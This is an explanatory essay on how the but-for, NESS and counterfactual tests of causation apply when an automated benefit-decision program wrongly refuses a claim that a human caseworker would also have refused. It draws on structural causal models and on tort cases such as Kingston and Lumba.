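# When an AI decision system causes harm that a human reviewer would also have done

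## The question, and three tests that answer it differently

Automated decision systems are computer programs that make decisions about individual people, or recommend decisions to someone who signs them. Public agencies use them to decide who receives benefits, insurers to decide which treatments to pay for, and courts to help decide who is released before trial. Many of these programs do work that people used to do, and people made mistakes at it. A program will therefore sometimes make a harmful decision that a human reviewer would also have made. Whether the program caused the harm is a version of an old problem in philosophy and in tort law, the branch of law that deals with compensation for wrongful injuries. The standard examples involve fires, poisonings and thrown rocks, and people still disagree about them.

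In an invented case, a man applies for a housing benefit he is entitled to. The office's program wrongly counts a one-off back payment as monthly income, which puts him over the income limit, and refuses the claim. A caseworker at the office makes the same mistake with back payments, and she would also have refused the claim if she had decided it on her own.

People who argue about a case like this are often arguing about four things at once. The first is causation, which is whether the program brought about the refusal. The second is harm, which is whether the program left the man worse off than he would otherwise have been. The third is liability, which is whether the agency, the software company or the caseworker is legally responsible for the refusal. The fourth is damages, which is how much a liable party owes.

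Finding that a defendant caused an injury does not settle whether the defendant is liable for it. *Causation* (Wright and Puppe, 2016), a survey of how lawyers, philosophers and economists use the concept, describes a "no worse off" limit on liability, under which a defendant who caused an injury may escape responsibility if it would almost certainly have occurred anyway through some other condition for which nobody is responsible. People often confuse this limit with the test for causation. Wright and Puppe partly blame the American Law Institute, whose Restatements set out US law for judges and for 75 years used phrases such as "legal causation" for both. Its third Restatement of tort law uses "factual causation" for what caused the injury and "scope of liability" for how far the defendant is liable for it.

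Lawyers similarly divide the causal requirement into cause in fact and proximate cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* illustrates the distinction with a man who knifes a woman, who then refuses medical treatment on religious grounds, knowing that she will die without it. The knifing is plainly a cause in fact of her death, but scholars dispute whether fact or policy determines if it is also the proximate cause. The benefit refusal raises a more basic problem because even cause in fact is unclear.

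### The three tests

The but-for test is the dominant test for cause in fact in both tort and criminal law. An event is a but-for cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test is attractive because it checks whether someone's act made a difference to the result. Justice Neil Gorsuch described the procedure in a 2020 employment discrimination opinion, quoted in the National Law Review's *‘But-For’ Causation Under Bostock*: "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". The test already matters for AI cases. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), which opens with two American teenagers who had disclosed suicidal thoughts to chatbots, treats but-for causation as a requirement for establishing liability.

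The NESS test, which Wright named in 1985, depends only on what actually happened, not on what would have happened otherwise. An event is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that actually held and were together sufficient for the outcome (NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set"). Because the event only has to be necessary for the set to be sufficient, not for the outcome to occur, a NESS cause need not be a but-for cause.

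The counterfactual comparative account (CCA) is a test of harm from moral philosophy. Under the CCA, an event harms someone if his life would have gone better without it, and otherwise does not harm him. Like the but-for test, it compares the actual world with a world that lacks the event, and it too has trouble with misfortunes that would have happened anyway. But the CCA compares levels of welfare, and a person's welfare can stay the same even when the cause of his misfortune changes. Someone could therefore hold without contradiction that a program caused a refusal and that it harmed nobody.

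### Preemption, overdetermination and causal models

An outcome that would have happened anyway can come about in two ways. *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason* (Hitchcock, 2007) illustrates both with poisoned coffee. In preemption, one cause brings about the outcome and so prevents a second from doing so. Assassin poisons Victim's coffee, and Victim drinks it and dies. Backup would have poisoned it if Assassin had not. In overdetermination, two or more causes operate at once, and each would have been enough alone. Assassin and Badgirl put identical lethal doses in the same cup at the same moment.

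We readily judge that Assassin caused the death when Backup stood idle. When two poisoners give their doses simultaneously, most people say that each caused the death, but the philosopher David Lewis, whose 1973 paper began the modern debate, said he had no clear intuition about this case. Writers also use the terms differently. Wright and Puppe apply "overdetermination" to both kinds of case and call the simultaneous kind "duplicative", while Hitchcock treats preemption and overdetermination as separate problems.

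To work out such cases without relying on intuition, philosophers and computer scientists write them down as structural causal models. A model of this kind is a set of variables together with equations that specify how each variable depends on the others. Hitchcock's model of Assassin and Backup has three variables, each with the value 1 for yes and 0 for no: A (Assassin poisons the coffee), B (Backup poisons it) and D (Victim dies). The equations are:

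- A = 1
- B = not-A
- D = A or B

One reads the equations from right to left, so the value of B depends on the value of A and not the reverse. The equation for A records a fact, because nothing else in the model determines A.

To find out what would have happened if Assassin had held back, we replace "A = 1" with "A = 0" and leave the other equations alone. Backup then steps in (B = 1) and Victim still dies (D = 1), so Assassin's poisoning is not a but-for cause of the death. This method also prevents us from inferring a change in a cause from a change in its effect. To suppose that Victim survived, we replace the equation for D with "D = 0". A stays at 1, so it would be a mistake to infer that Assassin held back.

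Joseph Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives the but-for test in this notation. X = x is a but-for cause of an outcome if X actually has the value x, the outcome actually occurs, and setting X to some other value x′ would prevent the outcome. The mathematics is trivial, but it is hard to choose variables and equations that fit the situation. Hitchcock considers that choice more of an art than a science.

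### Five ways to place a person beside the program

In the benefit office, let A = 1 if the program refuses the claim, H = 1 if the caseworker would refuse it when deciding on her own, and R = 1 if the office refuses it. H is the human-alone baseline, and its value is the same whether or not she ever opens the file. In the invented case, all three variables equal 1. The case doesn't specify how the office combines A and H, and there are at least five ways to do it. The last column of the table shows the value of R if we change A to 0 and nothing else.

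| Arrangement | How the office works | Equation | R if A = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel reviewer | Program and caseworker decide independently, and either refusal is enough | R = A or H | 1 |
| Joint approval | A refusal takes effect only if both refuse | R = A and H | 0 |
| Backup reviewer | The caseworker sees the claim only if the program does not refuse it | B = not-A and H; R = A or B | 1 |
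| Signing reviewer | The caseworker sees the program's output, then confirms or rejects it | R = S, where S is what she signs after seeing A | Depends on S |
| Replaced reviewer | The caseworker used to decide such claims and no longer sees them | R = A if the office deploys the program, H if it does not | 0 |

With a parallel reviewer, the program's refusal is not a but-for cause, because the caseworker's refusal would have been enough on its own. By the same reasoning, the caseworker's refusal is not a but-for cause either. As with the cup that held two doses, the but-for test gives the odd result that neither decision maker caused the refusal, even though each turned the man down.

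The parallel arrangement becomes a case of preemption if the program refuses the claim within a second and that refusal closes the file, so that the caseworker's refusal a week later has no claim left to act on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the textbook example, in which Suzy's rock shatters a bottle and Billy's rock, thrown just after, flies through the place where the bottle had stood. The but-for test gives the same verdict in the parallel and preemption cases, and the equation "R = A or H" is too coarse to distinguish them. Halpern handles the rock example by adding variables for whose rock actually hits.

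Joint approval gives the opposite result. If either the program or the caseworker had not refused, the claim would have gone through, so both refusals are but-for causes. An outcome can have several but-for causes. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bostock v. Clayton Cty* gives the example of a car accident that occurs both because the defendant ran a red light and because the plaintiff failed to signal a turn. Halpern's example is a forest that burns only if lightning strikes and an arsonist also drops a match. A software company that argued "the caseworker agreed with us" would weaken its own position here, since the program's refusal took effect only because she agreed.

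The backup reviewer case has the same structure as Hitchcock's Backup example. The program refuses the claim, and the caseworker never sees the file. If A is set to 0, the file reaches her desk and she refuses it, so B = 1 and R = 1. The program's refusal is therefore not a but-for cause, even though the program alone handled the claim. The caseworker's disposition to refuse is not a but-for cause either, because setting H to 0 while the program still refuses leaves R at 1. Verdicts like this are the main reason most philosophers do not accept the but-for test as a complete account of causation.

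One might try to rescue the test by describing the outcome more finely. The caseworker would have refused the man on Thursday, the program refused him on Tuesday, and without the program there would have been no Tuesday refusal. Wright and Puppe reject this move. By the same technique one could show that anything at all contributed to an injury, for instance the victim's hat, simply by writing the hat into the description of the injury. In their view the outcome that matters is the legally relevant injury, and its exact time usually forms no part of it. For the benefit claim, that means R should stand for the refusal and leave out the day of the week and the name of whoever refused. (If the two days' difference cost the man his flat, that would be another injury and would need a variable of its own.)

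### The signing reviewer

When a reviewer signs the decision, the facts of the story do not settle the but-for test. We know from H what the caseworker would do without seeing any output, and we know what she did after seeing a refusal. But the test depends on what she would have signed if the program had recommended approval.

Two caseworkers can both fit the story and still respond differently to the program's output. One trusts her own reading of back payments and refuses whatever the program recommends, so S = H and the output is not a but-for cause of the refusal. The other would also have refused unaided, but she follows the program's output once there is one, so S = A and the output is a but-for cause. The fact that a caseworker "would have refused anyway" therefore doesn't show that the output made no difference, because she might not have refused if the program had recommended approval.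 An office could look for evidence on this in the claims where the program recommended approval and the caseworker disagreed.

Her own signature is a but-for cause for either caseworker, since a signed approval would have meant payment.

### Output and deployment

The case where the program replaces the reviewer looks simplest, because the program decides alone. If it had approved the claim, the office would have paid, so the program's output is a but-for cause of the refusal. The caseworker's views are irrelevant to this test because she no longer reviews the claim.

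Now suppose instead that the program still misreads back payments but the office had never deployed it. The claim goes to the caseworker, who refuses it (H = 1), so the deployment is not a but-for cause of the refusal.

Halpern discusses a train case, due to the philosopher Ned Hall, with the same shape. An engineer flips a switch and sends a train down the right-hand track in place of the left-hand one. The tracks rejoin further on, and the train arrives just as it would have done. In *Causes and Explanations* (2013), an earlier paper on the same kind of model, the flip "merely helps to determine how the arrival is brought about". Deploying the program is like flipping the switch: it sends the claim down a different track, and both tracks end in refusal. (On definitions of cause more elaborate than the but-for test, Halpern shows, the verdict on the switch can depend on which variables the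 modeller picks for the tracks.)

So "the AI system caused it" is ambiguous. The man's lawyer can correctly say it, meaning that the program's decision in his case made the difference, and the agency can correctly deny it, meaning that introducing the program made no difference to him.

One way to remove the ambiguity is to state the alternative to the supposed cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "contrastive" accounts of causation, such as Jonathan Schaffer's, in which a full causal claim has four parts: this rather than that caused one outcome rather than another. In its example, Suzy steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill from an allergy. Stealing the cake rather than leaving the shop empty-handed caused her to be ill rather than well, but stealing it rather than paying for it did not. Likewise, the office refused the man rather than paying him because the program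 refused him rather than approving him, but not because the office used the program rather than the caseworker.

*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) makes the comparison part of its mathematical model, in which the blameworthiness of an action is always relative to an alternative action. The model treats a decision Y as the result of applying a policy f to the available information X. An action such as introducing a new system replaces f with another policy. In these terms, an output is a single value of Y, and a deployment is a change of f.

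The distinction between the deployment and the output also matters when the reviewer has not been replaced. If the same caseworker decided alone, without the program, R would equal H in all five arrangements. Since H = 1, the deployment is never a but-for cause of this man's refusal. The output is a but-for cause under joint approval, with a replaced reviewer, and with a signing reviewer who follows the screen.

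All this assumes that we know what the office would have been like without the program, which is a bigger assumption than it sounds. Wright and Puppe illustrate the problem with a driver who was ten miles an hour over the limit. They ask how fast he would have been going otherwise, or whether he would have been playing golf instead. An office without this program might have had this caseworker, a more careful colleague, a six-month backlog, or a rival company's program. The invented case stipulates this caseworker, but a real agency that defends its deployment by pointing to her would have to show that she is the right comparison.

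The verdict on one claim does not settle the verdict on the whole caseload either. Suppose the program has replaced the caseworker and wrongly refuses 100 valid claims in a year, and she would have refused 60 of them. The deployment is then a but-for cause of the other 40 refusals. Halpern separates actual causality, which concerns particular events, from type causality, which concerns general statements such as "smoking causes lung cancer". Evidence that the program raises the rate of wrongful refusals is evidence of type causality. It could be sound and still not help the man with the back payment, because his claim is one of the 60 that the caseworker would also have refused.

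## The NESS test and two fires that were each enough

When a program and a parallel reviewer both refuse a claim, the but-for test implies that neither of them caused the refusal. American judges faced the same problem a century ago, when sparks from railway engines started fires that merged with other fires.

### The merged fires

In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul and Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), the plaintiff claimed that one of the railway's engines had set fire to a bog beside his land in August 1918, and that the fire smouldered until October, when it flared up and burned his property. The railway replied that other fires had been moving towards the property the day it burned, but it did not show how they had started. The trial judge told the jurors to hold the railway liable if its fire was a material or substantial factor in the damage. The jurors found it liable, and the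 Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the verdict.

The facts were clearer in *Kingston v. Chicago and Northwestern Railway*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 1927. A fire started by the railway's locomotive merged with a fire of unknown origin and destroyed the plaintiff's property. Either fire alone would have destroyed it. The court held the railway liable for the whole loss, reasoning that otherwise two wrongdoers who each set a fire could both escape liability by pointing to the other's fire.

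The but-for test would let the parties responsible for both fires escape liability. The northeast and northwest fires would each have destroyed the property alone, so neither is a but-for cause. In *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, Wright (2001) calls it absurd to conclude that neither fire contributed.

The two courts differed on whether it matters how the other fire began. An older Wisconsin decision had excused a railway whose fire merged with one that nobody was responsible for, and the Minnesota court refused to adopt that rule. The *Kingston* court allowed that a natural fire might excuse the railway, but required the railway to prove that the northwest fire was natural, which the railway had not done. Wright keeps this dispute out of causation. A locomotive's fire burns a house in the same way whether it merges with a fire set by an arsonist or by lightning, so the other fire's origin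 can affect only liability, through the "no worse off" limit. Likewise, whether the caseworker's misreading of back payments was careless or excusable may affect what the agency owes, but not whether the program caused the refusal.

### From Hart and Honoré to Wright

The idea behind NESS is older than its name. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré took up John Stuart Mill's view that a cause, strictly speaking, is a whole set of conditions that together are enough for the effect. They counted a single condition as causally relevant if such a set would not be enough without it.

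The philosopher John Mackie described a similar idea in 1965, the INUS condition, which is an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, borrow his example of a short circuit that burns down a house. The short circuit is insufficient because the fire also needs something to burn. It is a necessary part of a set of conditions that are together sufficient, because the others would not be enough without it. The set is unnecessary because houses burn down in other ways too.

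Mackie used this idea only to describe general causal laws, as Wright and Ingeborg Puppe point out, and kept the but-for test for single events. Hart and Honoré applied theirs to single events, but with restrictions, one of which excluded people's reasons for acting. That restriction would make the test useless for a caseworker who refuses a claim because the program recommended it. Wright dropped the restrictions in 1985. Puppe, who did not know of Hart and Honoré's work or Mackie's, had published the same criterion in German five years earlier.

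### Working through the test

For the northeast fire in *Kingston*, the test has four steps:

1. List the conditions that actually held. Both fires were burning, the wind blew towards the property, dry fuel lay along the way, there was oxygen, no heavy rain fell, and the property was still there when the fire arrived.
2. Choose from the list a set that was enough for the destruction. Everything except the northwest fire will do.
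3. Take the northeast fire out of that set.
4. Check whether the rest is still enough. Wind, fuel and oxygen destroy nothing without a flame, so the northeast fire is a cause.

The same steps show that the northwest fire is a cause. When we leave a fire out of the set, we still assume that it burned, so we have to check that it did not prevent any of the listed conditions from holding. The last step also keeps out irrelevant facts. If the person who lit a fire had a pink ribbon in her hair, we can add the ribbon to a sufficient set, but the set is still sufficient without it.

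Suppose instead that the northwest fire had arrived an hour earlier and left only ash. Any set of conditions sufficient for the northeast fire to destroy the property must include the property still being there when that fire arrives. This condition was not met, although the northeast fire would have been enough if the northwest fire had not come first. Merged fires are duplicative causes and both count, but when one fire preempts the other, only the fire that destroyed the property counts.

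The distinction does not depend on timing. In one of Wright's examples, Bob poisons Mary's tea, and Dave shoots her dead before she drinks it. Even if the poison would have killed her at exactly the same moment, the shot is still the only cause, because the poisoned tea could kill Mary only if she drank it, and she did not.

One might hope for a simpler method, in which we remove the rival cause and then apply the but-for test to what is left. Jane Stapleton, a scholar of tort law, proposed a test of this kind, the "targeted but-for" test. It works when two hunters shoot a man simultaneously, but Wright shows that it fails for the tea. If we remove Dave's shot, Mary still dies. If we then remove the poison, she lives, so the poison comes out as a cause of a death by shooting. Stapleton added a rule against removing any factor that had preempted the one under examination. Wright replies that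 we can't follow the rule without already knowing which factor was the cause. (She had not always been his opponent on this. Wright, in *Dialogues on Causation with Stapleton*, says that until recently she agreed that such cases need the NESS test.)

The NESS test also covers contributions too small to do the damage alone. In *Warren v. Parkhurst*, a New York case of 1904, 26 mill owners each discharged a little sewage into a creek, and the combined stench made a downstream owner's land useless. Suppose that 15 discharges would have been enough. Then no single discharge was necessary or sufficient for the harm. But each was necessary for a set of itself and 14 others to be sufficient, so each was a cause under the test.

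Wright and Puppe disagree about unequal contributions. Suppose an office refuses any claim with at least 15 risk points, and the program gives a claim 15 points and the caseworker adds 11. The program's points are clearly a cause. Wright would also count the caseworker's. He would put her 11 points in a set with the true statement that the program gave at least 4, which reaches 15 only if her points are included. Puppe rejects this redescription of the program's score and would not count the caseworker's points as a cause.

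### The benefit refusal

In the benefit office, the NESS test and the but-for test give the same result for joint approval and for the output of a program that has replaced the reviewer, but different results in other cases.

| Arrangement | Program's refusal a but-for cause? | Program's refusal a NESS cause? | Caseworker a NESS cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel reviewer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Joint approval | Yes | Yes | Yes |
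| Backup reviewer | No | Yes | No |
| Signing reviewer | If she would have signed an approval | If she counted it as a reason to refuse | Yes |
| Replaced reviewer | Yes | Yes | No |

The case of the parallel reviewer has the same structure as the merged fires. The office's rule that one refusal is enough was sufficient when combined with either the program's refusal or the caseworker's. If the program's refusal had closed the file before she reached it, her later refusal would resemble a fire that arrives after everything has already burned.

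When there is a backup reviewer, the program's refusal and the office's rule again form a sufficient set. The caseworker could have caused the refusal only if the file had reached her desk, and it never did. Her readiness to refuse is like the poison in the tea that was never drunk. An agency that says "she would have refused him anyway" may be right, but under the NESS test that doesn't count against the program being a cause.

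The case of a reviewer who signs is harder to analyse because the program affects the outcome through her judgment. Her signature is a cause of the refusal, as it was under the but-for test. The program's output is also a cause if it was part of what led her to sign. Wright and Puppe say that a piece of information contributes to a decision if the person considered it and counted it in favour of the decision. The output therefore caused the refusal if the caseworker saw the recommendation and deferred to it, but not if she worked through the man's income herself and gave the recommendation no weight.

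Many caseworkers will do something in between. One might add up the man's income, wrongly conclude that he is over the limit, and then feel more certain because the program agrees. Suppose she would have refused him even if the program had recommended approval. Its output is then not a but-for cause, but it is a NESS cause, because she counted it among her reasons. Puppe doubts that causal laws govern human decisions at all, but she reaches the same verdict. On her account, causing someone's decision means giving them a reason they accept, even if they have others.

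The but-for test therefore requires evidence of what the caseworker would have signed if the program had recommended approval, while the NESS test requires evidence of how she actually reached her decision. Her signature doesn't show how she reached it, and Wright and Puppe concede that it is often hard to prove that one reason among many was a cause. An office could make this easier to prove by having caseworkers record a provisional decision before they see the program's output, although they would then be less like signing reviewers and more like parallel ones.

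### A switch that changes only the route

For the replaced reviewer, the harder question is whether the decision to deploy the program caused the refusal. The deployment was not a but-for cause, because the caseworker would have refused too. But it was a NESS cause, because it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that was enough for the refusal: the deployment, the program's misreading of back payments, and the absence of anyone to correct it. Without the deployment, the other two conditions would not have been enough, because the program would not have been in use. The caseworker's own mistake never occurred, because the program made the decision instead.

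Many people will find this hard to accept. By the same reasoning, the engineer in Hall's train example causes the train's arrival by flipping the switch, although both tracks lead there. Wright can't easily deny this, because his 2001 formulation treats a condition as a cause if it fits into the completed causal story "no matter how minimally or bizarrely". In his account, the rules on responsibility determine whether the contribution matters.

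One could add a requirement that the alternative to a cause would not also have led to the outcome. The switch and the deployment would then not count as causes, but neither would the program in the backup arrangement, where the alternative to its refusal was a referral to a caseworker who would also have refused. An adequate requirement has to distinguish the choice of a route from the act that completes it, and comparing outcomes alone cannot do this. Wright's broad notion of cause avoids the problem, but it makes "the deployment caused the refusal" a much weaker claim than it sounds, because the claim can be true even if the man lost nothing by the deployment.

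### Whether "sufficient" already means "causes"

Fumerton and Kress admire the NESS test but argue that it depends on the very concept it is supposed to explain. In one of Wright's examples, a ship cannot reach port because a bridge has collapsed and blocked the channel. A second bridge has collapsed further upriver. Wright says that only the first collapse caused the delay, since the ship never reached the second. But the second collapse blocked the only route to port, and the ship was below it. From these facts and the laws of nature, it follows that the ship could not arrive. Without the second collapse, this no longer follows. The second collapse therefore seems to pass the test.

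The second bridge has "lawful" sufficiency, which means that the facts and the laws of nature together guarantee the outcome. Facts can guarantee an outcome in this sense without causing it. For example, we can work out the height of a flagpole from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow does not cause that height. If Wright replies that he means *causal* sufficiency, Fumerton and Kress think he comes close to "defining causation as causation".

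The objection applies to the backup reviewer. Suppose the caseworker refuses every claim like this one, and the office sends her every claim the program does not refuse. Those two facts guarantee that the man will be refused, whatever the program does. Without her disposition to refuse, his refusal would not be guaranteed. If "sufficient" means only that the conditions guarantee the result, she caused a refusal she knew nothing about.

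Wright thanked Fumerton and Kress for showing him that he had to be more explicit about sufficiency. A set of conditions is sufficient in his sense only if every step in the relevant causal process actually took place, in the right direction. For a refusal by the caseworker, those steps include her receiving the file and deciding on it. This gives the right verdict, but we must already know what the steps of a causal process are, so the NESS test is doubtful as a definition of causation for someone who lacks the concept. It can still be useful to a court, which knows how fires spread and how offices process claims and needs a disciplined way to handle several causes at once. Fumerton and Kress accept that an account built on causal sufficiency could be valuable.

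They also raise a difficulty about chance. Jones plants a bomb in your house, set to explode when a radioactive atom decays, which might take a minute or two thousand years. It explodes after five minutes. No set of conditions beforehand was sufficient for the explosion, so the bomb is not a NESS cause, though it is plainly a but-for cause. If a neighbour had also planted an ordinary bomb, due to explode ten minutes after Jones's did, Jones's bomb would fail both tests, although it destroyed the house.

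A program that chooses its outputs partly at random raises the same problem, but only for the deployment. The program's refusal is enough under the office's rules, however it came about, but deploying the program was never sufficient to produce that refusal. Wright and Puppe reply that laws of nature still govern a partly random world, but they disagree about how to adapt the test. Puppe would count a condition that raised the objective probability of the result. Wright objects that anything that increased the risk of a harm would then count as a cause of the harm that occurred.

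### Safeguards that nobody tried to use

Omissions are even harder to analyze, and Wright admits that his first treatment of them was too brief. In *Saunders System Birmingham Co. v. Adams* (1928), a car rental company had failed to repair a car's brakes, and the driver who hit a pedestrian had not tried to use them. Neither omission was a but-for cause, because the driver would not have used working brakes, and the unrepaired brakes would have failed if he had used them. The court held that the company's omission was not a cause.

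In 1985 Wright argued that the driver's failure to brake was sufficient for the harm whatever the state of the brakes, while the defect would matter only if someone tried to brake. The legal scholar David Fischer pointed out that the same argument can be made for the defect, since defective brakes will not stop a car whatever the driver does. He concluded that courts decide such cases on policy.

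Wright's later reply depends on the order in which a safeguard works. Braking begins when the driver presses the pedal, and the condition of the brakes matters only after that. If the driver doesn't press the pedal, the defective brakes cannot contribute to the harm. Where there is no such order, both omissions are causes. If a fire will start unless two people each turn off a separate switch, and neither does, both cause it.

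A reviewer who signs off on the software's decisions could be in the driver's position. Suppose the override button is broken, and the caseworker never tries to override the refusal. On Wright's account, her failure to try is a cause of the harm and the broken button is not. The answer changes if she knew the button was broken and didn't try for that reason.

His account still counts a great many omissions as causes. Fumerton and Kress imagine a railway switchman who fails to prevent a collision. The collision would also not have happened if your brother, or Bill Gates, had been watching the switchman carefully, so their absence belongs in the sufficient set too. The same is true of everyone who might have audited the benefit office's program and did not. Fumerton and Kress do not consider this a serious objection to the test. No factual test could pick out the few people who matter, and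 the law identifies them by whether they had a duty to act.

### NESS in equations

The definition of actual cause that Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl built on structural causal models is close to a mathematical version of NESS. Roughly, it lets us hold some variables at chosen values and then apply the but-for test. For the parallel reviewer, with R = A or H, we set H to 0. R now depends on A, so the program's refusal is a cause. Setting H to 0 does the same job as leaving the other fire out of the set. (Halpern's later modification of the definition permits fewer such settings.)

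The equations also help with the shadow and the flagpole, because they specify which variable depends on which. This moves the circularity into the writing of the equations, since whoever writes them must already know the direction of dependence. The mathematics doesn't settle the problem of omissions either, because the definition gives puzzling results in some cases where two safeguards fail together.

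### How far the courts have gone

For most of the twentieth century, American courts handled merged causes with the phrase the *Anderson* jury heard, "substantial factor." Under this test, a defendant's conduct is a cause if it was a substantial factor in bringing about the harm. Wright and Puppe regard the phrase as a label for a conclusion the court has reached some other way. "Factor" restates the question of whether the conduct was a cause, and "substantial" adds a judgment about importance that belongs to the question of responsibility.

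The Second Restatement of tort law had a more definite rule for cases with two sufficient forces, but it required both forces to be "actively operating". Wright illustrates the problem with the example of a chain that should hold 200 pounds. Bob lets a link rust until it can hold only 150, and Carol loads the chain with 220. The rust and the overload were each enough to break it. But rust is a passive condition, so the rule applies to neither. A dormant error in a program's income rules might raise the same problem.

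The Third Restatement (2010) keeps the but-for test in section 26 and adds section 27 for "multiple sufficient causes". Under section 27, when several acts occur and each would have been a but-for cause of the physical harm at the same time if the others had been absent, each counts as a cause. The official comments rely on NESS, but Wright and Puppe complain that the rule does not capture NESS and that its wording has the same defect as Stapleton's test. If Dave had not shot Mary, she would have died from the tea at the same moment, so the undrunk poison would count as a cause under section 27. The comments limit section 27 to duplicative causes without explaining how to recognise them, and leave preemption cases to section 26.

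Section 27 would suit the case of the parallel reviewer, but it covers only physical harm, and losing a housing benefit is not physical harm. It fits the case of the backup reviewer less well. If that case goes back to section 26, the program does not count as a cause under the but-for test, which is the problem NESS was meant to solve.

Judges have been slower than scholars to adopt the test. West wrote in *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* that American courts did not appear to use it. Wright and Puppe, however, cite two federal appeal decisions that accepted it, from 2009 and 2012, although the 2009 decision found that the facts did not satisfy it. Wright (2021) reports in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes* that courts increasingly accept the test when they learn of it, though he is not a neutral observer.

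The U.S. Supreme Court took different approaches to causation in two 2014 cases. In *Burrage v. United States*, a case about a drug dealer whose customer died, the court required but-for causation but left room for possible exceptions. In *Paroline v. United States*, it had to decide what one man owed a victim of child abuse when a great many people possessed images of her. No single possessor was necessary to her losses or sufficient for them. The court described alternatives to the but-for test as a kind of legal fiction, but Wright and Puppe read the decision as relying on NESS reasoning to find that each possessor was a cause.

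British courts developed their own exceptions. In the Scottish case *Wardlaw v. Bonnington Castings* (1956), a worker developed lung disease from silica dust, and his employer was at fault for only part of the dust. The House of Lords held the employer liable because that part had made a "material contribution" to the disease. West finds the phrase so vague that a judge can establish causation by intuition, and recommends replacing it with NESS, which was little known in Scotland.

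The UK Supreme Court came close to NESS reasoning in *FCA v. Arch* (2021), a test case about insurance during the Covid-19 pandemic. Some businesses had policies that covered losses from disease within a set distance, often 25 miles. The insurers argued that the government would have closed the businesses anyway because of cases elsewhere, so the local cases had made no difference. The court rejected this use of the but-for test. It imagined 20 people who push a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. No one person's push was necessary or sufficient, but it seemed right to the court to call each person's involvement a cause. In the same way, each case of the disease was a cause of the national restrictions.

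The judgment concerned what the insurers had agreed to cover, so it does not settle the test for negligence. But a situation like the bus example could easily arise in an office where a program and two caseworkers vote on each claim and two votes are enough to refuse it. If all three vote to refuse a claim, it would still have been refused without any one of those votes. Under both the court's reasoning about the bus and the NESS test, all three votes caused the refusal, including the program's.

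## What courts do when the harm would have happened anyway

An agency could accept that its program caused the refusal and still argue that it owes the man nothing, because the caseworker would have refused him too. Judges are familiar with this argument. Officials who detained someone through a defective procedure argue that the correct one would also have led to detention, and doctors who failed to attend a patient argue that they would not have done anything useful if they had come. The argument sometimes succeeds, depending largely on whether the hypothetical decision would have been lawful.

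### A secret policy and one pound

From April 2006 to September 2008, the British government had two policies on detaining foreign prisoners who had finished their sentences and faced deportation. The published policy favoured release, but officials applied a secret one that came close to a blanket ban on release. Officials used it to detain Walumba Lumba, a Congolese citizen who had served a sentence for wounding, and Kadian Mighty, a Jamaican citizen who had served one for a drug offence. Both men sued for false imprisonment, the tort of confining someone without lawful authority.

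The Court of Appeal rejected the men's claims. They might have absconded or reoffended, so officials would inevitably have detained them under the published policy as well. In the court's view, that made the detention lawful.

Nine justices of the UK Supreme Court heard the next appeal, *Walumba Lumba (Congo) 1 and 2 v Secretary of State* (2011). They held the government liable by six to three, and set the damages at £1 by the same margin, with a different three dissenting. Lawyers remember the case for that combination, but only Lords Dyson, Collins and Kerr were in the majority on both questions.

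A claimant can succeed in false imprisonment without having suffered any loss. Lord Dyson, who gave the lead judgment in *Lumba*, listed only two ingredients of the tort, a detention and the absence of lawful authority for it. A person can therefore sue even if he never knew that someone had locked him in. In negligence, by contrast, a claimant who has suffered no damage has no claim. Once the men in *Lumba* had proved that officials detained them, the government had to show lawful authority. It could not do so by describing a lawful decision that it had never made, because the law of false imprisonment, Lord Dyson wrote, "does not permit history to be rewritten in this way".

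In his view, an error makes a detention unlawful only if it is of a kind that could affect the decision to detain, though the claimant need not show that it changed the result. If the policy required an official of one grade to sign and an official of another grade signed, for example, the detainee would have no claim.

The hypothetical lawful decision became relevant again when the court assessed damages, which aim to put a claimant where he would have been without the tort. In an earlier case, police had reviewed a man's detention two hours and twenty minutes late. The Court of Appeal had upheld an award of £500, even though he would have stayed in the cell if the review had been on time. Lord Dyson thought this was wrong because the man had lost nothing, unlike a detainee whom a timely review would have freed. Lumba and Mighty would also have been detained anyway, so they had lost nothing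 either.

Lords Phillips, Brown and Rodger would have gone further and found no tort, because the men would have been in lawful detention anyway. Lords Hope and Walker and Lady Hale agreed that there was a tort but thought £1 was too little. Lord Walker proposed £1,000 for each man, Lady Hale £500, and Lord Hope substantially less than £1,000. Samantha Knights, a barrister, sided with these three in *Case Comment* (Knights, 2011), arguing that the state should not be able to breach its own policy without paying something for it. The majority worried about where such awards would end. If judges could add money simply to mark the importance of a right, Lord Dyson saw no reason why they should stop at false imprisonment, or at torts committed by the state.

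The Supreme Court applied the same approach soon afterwards in *Kambadzi*, a case about missed detention reviews. UKSC Blog's *Case Comment* on that decision summarises the rule as "Causation goes to damages, not to liability".

### Bostridge, Lewis and GE

Unlike the government in *Lumba*, the defendant in *Bostridge v Oxleas NHS Foundation Trust* (2015) had no power of its own to detain lawfully. Lee Bostridge, who has schizophrenia, was living outside hospital under a treatment order that was invalid for a technical reason. The trust relied on the order to recall him and kept him in hospital for 442 days. Nobody noticed the flaw, and a tribunal reviewed his case twice and found both times that he needed to stay. When the mistake was discovered, the trust released him, and he went back into hospital under a lawful order the same day.

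Admitting Bostridge lawfully would have required two doctors and either a relative or an approved mental health professional. His lawyers argued that *Lumba* reduces damages only when the defendant had the power to detain the claimant itself. The Court of Appeal disagreed. It had to ask what would have happened without the tort, and it considered the route to the same result "unlikely to be significant". Bostridge received nominal damages. So a defendant can rely on a lawful decision that other people would have made.

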